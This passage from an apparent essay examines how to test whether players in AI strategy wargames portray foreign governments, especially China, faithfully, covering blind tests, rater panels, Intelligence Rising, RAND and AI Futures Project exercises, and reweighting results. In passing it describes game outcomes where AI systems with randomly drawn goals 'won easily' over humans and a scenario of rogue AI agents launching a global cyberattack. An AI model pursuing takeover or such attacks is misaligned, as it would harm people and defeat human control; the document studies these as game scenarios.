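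If experts can tell the game's decisions from real ones, the organiser needs to know how. They may have recognised a decision from the news, in which case that question doesn't count. They may have noticed that players write more bluntly than officials, which is easy to fix. It is more interesting if they noticed that the game's decisions came too quickly or upset no one at home.

Very low scores are informative too. A guesser gets four or fewer right only 0.6 per cent of the time. An expert who does that badly can tell the two sets apart but mislabels them because they find the players' China more convincing than the real one. An American specialist in April 1998 might well have labelled a secret Indian nuclear test "game" and a slow policy review "real".

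### The same scenario with different casts

Organisers can give the same brief to ordinary participants, area experts and students from the country concerned, and see whether their choices differ. If they don't, the result depends less on who played the role. All the groups may still be wrong in the same way, since they share a brief, rules and often a facilitator.

With few sessions, even a large difference between casts is hard to interpret. Suppose seven of ten ordinary teams steal an American laboratory's model, but only one of five specialist teams does. If the cast made no difference and eight of the fifteen sessions were going to end in theft anyway, the specialists would still have one theft or none about 10 per cent of the time.

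Researchers have run games with enough players for such comparisons, though mostly to study other questions. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a crisis game with 580 players to study how new technologies affect the risk of nuclear war. The teams played one side against a scripted adversary. Schneider told The Record that her players had included former heads of state, leaders of AI companies and military cyber officers from several regions, so her team could compare how cyber and nuclear experts play. That comparison is about how expertise affects a cabinet's decisions in a crisis, not how well players represent a foreign government.

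The game's countries were fictional. *Wargames as Data* (2023) calls that choice understandable because players tend to caricature scenarios that resemble the real world. An organiser could test for caricature by assigning China to one group of players and an invented country with the same brief to another.

In the Taiwan Strait experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the experts all played the American side. They had a wide range of nationalities but leaned towards an American perspective. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of the AI weapon, the crew's training and China's posture. Of these, only China's posture, as the researchers wrote it, had a detectable effect on the human teams' choices.

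Language can also cause differences between casts. FFI (2008), a report by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used a game to study teamwork and found that players planned most when their English was good and they were low on two cultural traits, acceptance of unequal power and discomfort with uncertainty. If Chinese students play Beijing in English and plan less than British students do, their English may explain part of the gap, so each cast should play in its own language where possible. *Crisis management simulations* (2015) describes an attempt to compare American and British teams in an emergency-management game. The pilot showed that such an experiment was feasible but produced no results on culture.

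### Comparing moves with later events

The most demanding test is to compare the team's moves with what the actor went on to do. Researchers can also apply it to a conflict that has already ended, as in Green's role-playing experiments. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) counted exact matches and also assessed how useful the forecasts were, since a forecast can be useful without being strictly right. An AI game also needs to allow for near misses, such as a Chinese team restricting exports of one mineral when Beijing later restricts another.

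Armstrong describes how high-ranking American officers used role-playing to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail to achieve its military objectives and that not bombing at all would be better. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. The officers' forecast was correct, but they could have made it while misunderstanding why North Vietnam would hold out.

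According to Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, predictions that match real outcomes suggest that a game has some validity, but they do not confirm each simplifying assumption behind it. Rob Johnston, in his study for the Center for the Study of Intelligence, warned that an analyst can be right by accident and recommended reviewing every case, whether or not the forecast came true.

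An AI game also diverges from real events as it is played. If the American team nationalises a laboratory that stays private in reality, the Chinese team's later moves are responses to something that never happened. Usually only the first turn can be compared with reality, so it makes sense to base it on a real event and to play several different first turns. Portrayals of companies are easier to check, because labs disclose more than governments do. Players' 2024 portrayals can already be compared with how the labs behaved in 2026.

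### Raters who share the players' picture

The main objection is that raters and players may share the same picture of the adversary. Johnston saw how easily that happens when he joined a red team at the US Defense Department. Seven of its eleven members had doctorates, and only one came from the region they were representing. That man kept interrupting with remarks such as "They wouldn't do that", and explained how kinship worked there and why a tactic needed too much direct communication. Johnston thought the others discounted this knowledge because the man lacked academic credentials. The adversaries in the team's scenarios often behaved like educated, white, middle-class Americans, and a panel of experts like those on the team would probably have approved of the portrayal.

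Military training has the same problem. CIMSEC's *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* observes that American officers who play enemy commanders have absorbed their own navy's doctrine and find it hard to set aside.

Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing raters of different nationalities and, because nationality alone is not enough, different schools of thought. In a 1987 survey of 1,373 Chinese people, which Johnston cites, a quarter said that democracy meant guidance by the centre, that is, the Communist Party and its officials. Only 6.6 per cent said it meant electing leaders and 3.4 per cent limited and divided power, and these respondents tended to be young, urban and at college. As an American student in 1989, Johnston had expected the government to compromise with the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Interviews in and around Beijing years later taught him that many residents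 had seen the students as a return of the Cultural Revolution's Red Guards. A Chinese rater from the student movement might therefore have shared his mistake, which an older Beijing resident might have corrected.

For an AI game, a useful panel might include someone who thinks Beijing is racing to AGI, someone who thinks it mainly wants wide adoption, and someone trained in a country that is neither China nor an American ally. If they give a move the same score for the same reason, their agreement is less likely to come from shared assumptions. They should score each move individually before discussing it, so that nobody can talk over a panelist who thinks Beijing wouldn't make that move.

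Secret decisions are harder to test. NSI's *Social Science Validation and Validity Concepts* points out that much of human social behaviour is unobservable, which makes it harder for experts to judge a model and for users to trust it. No panel, however varied, has seen Xi settle an argument about AI. The blind test contains only public decisions, and later events can't be used to check decisions that stay secret.

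Players can at least predict the public results of secret decisions and record their predictions beforehand. During a trade truce between Washington and Beijing, for example, teams playing China could write down how likely they think Beijing is to extend it and on what terms. A prediction that Beijing will protest about something deserves no credit. The best events to predict are ones where the two briefs for China disagree, such as joint testing of advanced models.

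Suppose the team with the frontier brief gives a 10 per cent chance that Beijing will agree to joint testing by a set date, and the team with the adoption brief gives 40 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If Beijing doesn't agree by then, the frontier team scores 0.01 and the adoption team 0.16. If it does, they score 0.81 and 0.36. One event isn't enough to judge which brief is more accurate, but a year of such predictions might start to show it.

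Even a correct prediction would not show how the leadership reached its decision. Organisers who describe how Beijing would secretly use a stolen model should label the claim untested.

### What a game report should disclose

Readers can judge a foreign role only if they know who played it. The catalogue entry for Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* briefly lists the kinds of players (government, military, industry and students), their number, the size of the teams and the game's format, which was one-sided with two moves and no adjudication. The Hoover Institution publishes the game's materials, including a facilitator guide, so that others can run it.

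A report on an AI strategy game should also state the limits of the foreign team's knowledge. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2019) advises analysts to attach a note to each move on the team's credible expertise. When a move connects two subjects, the note should cover both, because a game is too short for players to teach each other their fields. If a Chinese team trades chips for inspections, readers need to know whether any one member understood both export controls and Chinese secrecy rules.

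Privacy limits what organisers can disclose about players. Lamparth and colleagues published their data and code but withheld information that would breach players' privacy. Organisers of a small game should report counts without names, and blur any count low enough to identify a Chinese citizen. A disclosure might read like this, with all details invented.

The organisers ran twelve sessions, each with three players on the Chinese team. Most worked in AI policy or engineering. Fewer than five of the 36 had lived in China, none had worked for its government, and all played in English. The organisers wrote the brief from public sources and scripted China's first move. Three China specialists who did not play rated 40 moves. They thought the teams understood China's goals but underestimated its constraints, and they disagreed about how Beijing decides. In a blind test, one specialist identified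 16 of 20 decisions correctly, mainly because the game's decisions met no opposition at home. Eight recorded predictions concern events that have not happened yet. No one has tested the teams' secret moves, which include every theft.

The results of role-fidelity tests belong beside the findings, because a reader who sees "China stole the model in nine of twelve games" in a summary may never reach an appendix. Organisers should choose their tests before the first session and publish all the results, including those of any tests the team failed.

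## How distorted roles change conclusions about races and cooperation

When a foreign role fails its tests, readers also need to know which way the failure pushed the result. Suppose an AI strategy game ends without an agreement to slow development because the players representing China assumed Beijing is racing and refused every offer. That game makes cooperation look harder than it may be. If another game ends with a treaty because the players gave Beijing their own fears about AI, it makes cooperation look easier than it may be. An official who read only the first report might want to speed up American research, and one who read only the second might want to offer Beijing a pause, though neither game would have taught its players anything about China.

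A single game can also contain errors in both directions. In an early online game of Intelligence Rising, which its players later wrote about, the American team spent six years of game time seeking an agreement to stop most research that makes AI more capable. China signed but secretly built up its cyber power. When Alphabet broke the agreement by pursuing AGI, China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China won anyway, then spent years checking the safety of an advanced AI system before fully deploying it.

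The players' own accounts give reasons to doubt two conclusions that readers could draw from this: that Beijing will exploit any treaty, and that it is the government most likely to enforce one. One of the Americans admitted wavering between modelling a real administration and playing an altruist who had somehow got into government. The player who represented China thought the portrayal was too calculating about influence abroad, since Chinese politicians probably care more about keeping their positions at home.

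### What Intelligence Rising's games suggest about China

The facilitators drew several conclusions about China from their 43 games. Each might reflect something true about China, the players' own assumptions, or the rules.

They report that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States. This has some support outside the game, since Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for human control of AI, though they have given up little by doing so. The portrayal may also have come from the players themselves, many of whom were already worried about AI risk and would have brought that worry to any role. If they portrayed the two governments as about equally careful, projection is enough to explain it, because the same sort of people played both.

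If China came out ahead, something else must have favoured it. Western players know the unflattering details of American politics, such as lobbying and quarrels in Congress. They know much less about Chinese politics, so they may have imagined a government that carries out whatever it decides. The rules would have reinforced this impression, because only the American team could lose an election. A Chinese player who cared about safety could keep the same policy throughout the game.

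A team's caution may also depend on how far ahead it is. In the early online game, China spent years on safety checks only after it had defeated everyone who might have overtaken it, and an American team in that position might have done the same. Every team writes down how it divides its research effort each turn, so organisers could test this by comparing the share spent on safety by Chinese and American teams that were equally close to the lead. The facilitators relied instead on their memories and an incomplete set of record forms for ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements.

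The players representing the Chinese company and the Chinese government usually acted as one team without being told to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this has a basis in fact, since the Chinese state intervenes more often in private firms, which they describe as representing its interests. But the founder of DeepSeek says he wants AGI, while the government's published targets are about adoption, so a real company could take the state's money and chips and still pursue its own aim. Because the cooperation was unprompted, it is good evidence of what the players believed about China, but much weaker evidence about China itself.

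The choice of teams also limited how players could represent China. Avin and colleagues wanted the game to explore how relations between states and corporations develop as AI advances, but their early version had only one Chinese company, Tencent. Without a domestic competitor, Tencent's players could not complain that a ministry favoured Alibaba or threaten to leave a national project to a weaker firm. Organisers could add another Chinese company and give it a brief that conflicts with the government's.

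The picture of a united China distorts conclusions about races and cooperation in opposite ways. China looks like a more dangerous competitor because a government and company that plan together lose no time arguing. It also looks like a more reliable treaty partner because an agreement signed by the government seems to bind its companies too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw American companies go behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones did. A negotiator who took that at face value would worry about whether Beijing intends to comply and overlook whether it can make its own laboratories comply.

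The three facilitators, who between them ran all 43 games, also say they became more accepting of China "winning". Part of the reason may be that, since one unsafe system leads to a bad outcome for everyone, a careful Chinese victory is better than a careless American one. That argument holds even if the players portrayed China inaccurately.

How much better it is depends on what a Chinese victory would be like, and the game ends just as that would begin. In summarizing the early online game, the facilitator described the worldwide communist rule that followed China's victory in one sentence and assumed that countries outside the conflict were largely unaffected. The China that the facilitators came to accept was also played mostly by Europeans and Americans, under rules the facilitators had helped write. The facilitators may have grown comfortable with people like themselves playing China.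 They also followed AI news throughout those four years, so the games may not be what changed their minds.

Their new view affects advice about racing. In the earlier calculation about two labs that are ready to deploy, a player should hold back only if a safe victory for the rival is worth more than the chance that the player's own system is safe. Someone who can live with a Chinese victory values it more and will be more willing to wait. That may well be wise, but it depends on a judgement about values and Chinese politics that the games did not test.

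### Realistic play and failed negotiations

Gruetzemacher and colleagues remark that when players portrayed the leaders of China or the United States more realistically, races more often led to negotiations near the end of the game. Under time pressure, those negotiations usually failed to find an arrangement that satisfied both states. When the two sides did draft one, defections often followed, and then cyberattacks or fighting in the closing minutes.

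If this is right, better role-playing would make talks more common without making them succeed. But the facilitators decided which play was realistic without giving their criteria. A facilitator who expects great powers to bargain late and badly will see players who do so as realistic. To avoid this, organisers could ask China specialists to rate each team's realism from the early turns alone, before anyone knows how the game ended.

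Time pressure may also explain why negotiations fail. Players in a four-hour game may have ten minutes for a treaty that would take diplomats years. In the early online game, an American player had about two minutes to respond when Alphabet broke the agreement, and did nothing. Real governments usually have longer, although they also have more people to persuade. Organisers could give some groups an extra hour for the final negotiation. If those talks still failed, the players' goals would be a likelier explanation than the deadline.

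After parties sign an agreement, facilitators sometimes run a defection check. They ask each party in secret whether it will comply, and indicate how easy cheating would be based on how much effort the parties put into verification. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly, at least one team with substantial research resources usually defected. The question itself may give a team the idea of cheating.

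The rule also limits what the games can show about verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chances lie in recognising the danger early, building trust over years and signing treaties with rigorous verification. The advice is sensible, but the designers had already decided that verification makes cheating harder, so the games could hardly have led to a different conclusion about verification.

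### Roles that are unrealistic on purpose

Organisers sometimes want an unrealistic role. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario's plan, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Thomas Kwa has played in two of the group's tabletop exercises, each with an openly idealised government. In one, which used a scenario similar to Plan A, the American leadership was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than he expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the other, China had the more worried and competent leadership, which considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players, including the labs and Europe, acted roughly as the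 group expects them to. One person played the AI systems and drew their goals at random from a mixture of good and bad ones.

| | Cautious, competent Washington | Cautious, competent Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | The longest possible pause | To prevent both a catastrophe and American dominance |
| What it could offer or threaten | A share in the future to a rival that was behind | Very little to an American government that was ahead |
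| Result | Humans won easily | AI systems won easily |

Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could still win the race by accepting some risk that AI systems would take over, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the other exercise, China could not match American computing power and had nothing to offer a front-runner that did not fear a takeover.

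The comparison rests on one game of each kind, and the games may have differed in more than which government was cautious. The players and the AI systems' goals could also have changed the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more boldly and pressed for a deal earlier. The second scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left Beijing little time. Kwa keeps his role private under the exercise's confidentiality rules, so readers can't tell how much of the negotiating he saw.

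Despite these limits, the idealised roles were legitimate because everyone knew about them. They let the organisers ask what would happen if one government took the danger seriously, without assuming that it does. The answer was that if Beijing wanted a pause and Washington didn't, Beijing would probably lack the means to get one. That answer doesn't require Beijing to want a pause, but Kwa's claim that a Chinese government would accept almost any American offer depends on whether someone played China's ordinary interests well.

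An undeclared distortion is more dangerous because readers take it as part of the forecast. The rules of the Contrary Research game give players a timeline in which China steals from its rival, along with the statement "This is the trajectory the world is on."

A declaration should name the trait the organisers changed, describe the role they would consider realistic, and state the question the change is meant to answer. Kwa's exercises would also be easier to interpret alongside two more, one in which neither government is unusually cautious and one in which both are. If humans lost only when Washington was reckless, bargaining power would be a good explanation. If they also lost with two cautious governments, the organisers would have to look for another explanation, such as how late the scenario begins.

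### Reweighting the results

When organisers know that their players favoured one version of Beijing, they can correct for it with simple arithmetic. All the numbers in this example are invented. A Beijing that wants to reach AGI first accepts an agreement to slow down in 10 per cent of games. A Beijing that mainly wants wide adoption accepts in 60 per cent. If the racing version appears in a share *r* of the games, the overall rate of agreement is

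0.10 × *r* + 0.60 × (1 − *r*) = 0.60 − 0.50*r*.

Suppose the players representing Beijing race in 80 per cent of games, and agreements appear in 10 per cent of those games and 60 per cent of the others. Agreements then appear in 20 per cent of all games. If China experts think Beijing is only 40 per cent likely to race, reweighting the same games raises that figure to 40 per cent.

Correcting a distorted role can reverse the advice. Suppose an agreement would be worth 10 to Washington, and making the offer would use up time and political capital worth 3, whatever Beijing answers. The offer is then worth making if Beijing's chance of accepting is above 30 per cent.

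| Share of racing Beijings | Agreements | Should Washington make the offer? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent, as the players chose | 20 per cent | No |
| 60 per cent | 30 per cent | Break-even |
| 40 per cent, as the experts think | 40 per cent | Yes |
| 20 per cent | 50 per cent | Yes |

The advice changes once the racing share falls below 60 per cent. That threshold is more useful to an official than either rate of agreement, because specialists disagree about Beijing's aims. If half the specialists put the racing share at 70 per cent and half at 30, the expected rate of agreement is 25 per cent if the first group is right and 45 per cent if the second is. The report should then say that the advice depends on which group is right.

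The corrected figure can also rest on very few games. If 40 of 50 games had a racing Beijing and 10 an adoption-focused one, the 60 per cent acceptance rate would come from six agreements in ten games. If the true rate were 40 per cent, six or more agreements would still occur about 17 per cent of the time, but the reweighted figure would be 28 per cent and the offer would no longer be worth making. Organisers who expect to reweight should therefore run more games of the version their players tend to avoid.

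The organisers also need to classify each game before the Chinese team answers the offer. If an organiser labels a team "racing" because it refused to slow down, racing teams will refuse almost by definition. Assigning the two briefs at random avoids this and lets them choose how many games to run with each.

Reweighting cannot correct errors within a role, because it changes how much each version of Beijing counts but not how either one behaves. For example, the players of both versions might forget that the armed forces would object to foreign inspectors. If that objection would have blocked half of the agreements, the true rates would be 5 and 30 per cent. Even if Beijing certainly wanted wide adoption, the chance of agreement would only just reach the break-even point, and any chance that it was racing would lower the figure. With the experts' 40 per cent share for the racing version,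 the chance would be 20 per cent, and the organisers would have no sign that anything was wrong. The players could also have missed a reason to accept, such as relief from chip controls, in which case the reweighted figure would be too low.

The calculation also assumes that every agreement lasts. If half of them collapsed because somebody cheated, and a broken agreement were worth nothing, Beijing would have to accept more than 60 per cent of the time for the offer to be worth making, and even the adoption-focused Beijing in the example does not accept that often. Finally, the method assumes that Beijing is one of two types and never changes. A real government might want wide adoption only until it sees an American laboratory pulling ahead.

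### Conclusions that survive a poorly played role

Some findings need a faithful foreign player and others don't.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something could happen | Yes, if the real actor has the means to do it | Several labs reach radically transformative AI together, and one unsafe system ruins the outcome for all |
| Our own plans have a gap | Yes, though its urgency depends on what the adversary is likely to do | Nobody knows which agency should respond first |
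| If an actor had a certain goal, it would meet certain obstacles | Mostly, if someone played the actors who create the obstacles well | A cautious Beijing has little to offer a Washington that is ahead |
| Something happens often | No | Late negotiations usually fail |
| Beijing would accept or refuse certain terms | No | China would sign almost any pause that Washington proposed |
| One government is more careful than another | No | China is at least as diligent on safety as the United States |

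A game in which nobody plays the foreign government can still reveal gaps in plans. RAND, an American policy institute, ran seven two-hour games for *Infinite Potential* between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirs up Americans who are angry about AI taking jobs, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players acted only as American policymakers. They struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, and found that state and local officials might face the campaign without clear communication with federal agencies.

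Those gaps would be real even if Beijing never planned such a campaign, because another attacker could exploit them. But how much to spend on closing them depends partly on how likely the attack is, and the script assumed it would happen. Another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series supports the first point. Players acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was again a central problem, though the attacker wasn't China.

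One finding in RAND's report goes further than the games can support. Players concluded that the adversary's messages succeeded because the public already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. That may be true, but no one played the public, and the scenario specified in advance that the campaign would cause trouble.

Playing the adversary can also expose gaps in a country's own planning. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025) describes a game at Syracuse University in which 25 experts, including current and former American officials, spent two days planning an invasion of Taiwan on Beijing's behalf. They came to question the scenarios that dominate American planning, in which China lands a huge force and strikes American bases first. The experts may have misjudged Beijing too, but if they found another course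 that the Chinese armed forces could follow, an American plan that prepares only for the standard invasion is incomplete.

Even a claim that something is possible needs checking against the actor's constraints, because in a free-form game a player can propose almost any move and a lenient facilitator may allow it. Before an organiser reports that Beijing could merge its leading laboratories in a month, someone who knows China's ministries should confirm that this is feasible.

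### How officials and the press have used game results

In July 2026 members of two US House committees took part in a war game about AI-enabled cyberattacks, hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The game began with a vast Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, which American officials could read as pressure, a blockade or preparation for an invasion. Suspected Chinese hackers then attacked the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need.

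The members played American officials. According to a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, the simulated attacks came from an AI agent trained on public information about both countries' cyber strategies and on academic research. Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, drew a broad lesson: "This is the time to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race".

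McCaul had also heard extensive briefings from companies, so the game was not the only basis for his conclusion, but it gives that conclusion little support. The agent's job was to attack, and the release mentions nobody playing a Chinese leadership that had to decide whether to attack. The game therefore couldn't show whether a larger American lead would deter Beijing or frighten it into acting sooner. The game was better suited to the members' practical questions, such as which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run them. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reported that American intelligence agencies do not think China is planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

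The story changed again in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, whose article *США испугались китайского интеллекта* ("The US took fright at Chinese intelligence") reported that, according to the committee, the simulation had shown that advanced AI models could seriously threaten American infrastructure. The committee's release had said only that members examined how such attacks could do damage. The designers had assumed the threat when they wrote the scenario, but Kommersant presented it as a finding.

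Intelligence Rising has been treated similarly, but with the opposite lesson. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead companies to adopt unsafe technology. The article described the teams, cards and dice but not who the players were, so readers could not know that many of them already shared that alarm. The fact that companies never delayed deployment in a game is some evidence about incentives, but it is not independent confirmation of a reckless race if the players already expected one.

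Press coverage can preserve the distinction between a forecast and a deliberately idealised case. Semafor described the AI Futures Project's previous scenario as a gloomy prediction, and Plan A as advocacy for a temporary pause by the United States and China. The group had made this easy by labelling Plan A in its announcement. Organisers of games could do the same by stating at the start of a summary which roles they scripted, which they idealised and who played the rest.

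Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring Intelligence Rising to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, to help them see that AI development needs some coordination. That could work well as a teaching exercise. If he also wanted evidence from the sessions, he would learn more by having the officials play the American government, because they know who would object to a pause and how long a decision takes. If they played Beijing, their moves would mainly show what the administration expects from China.
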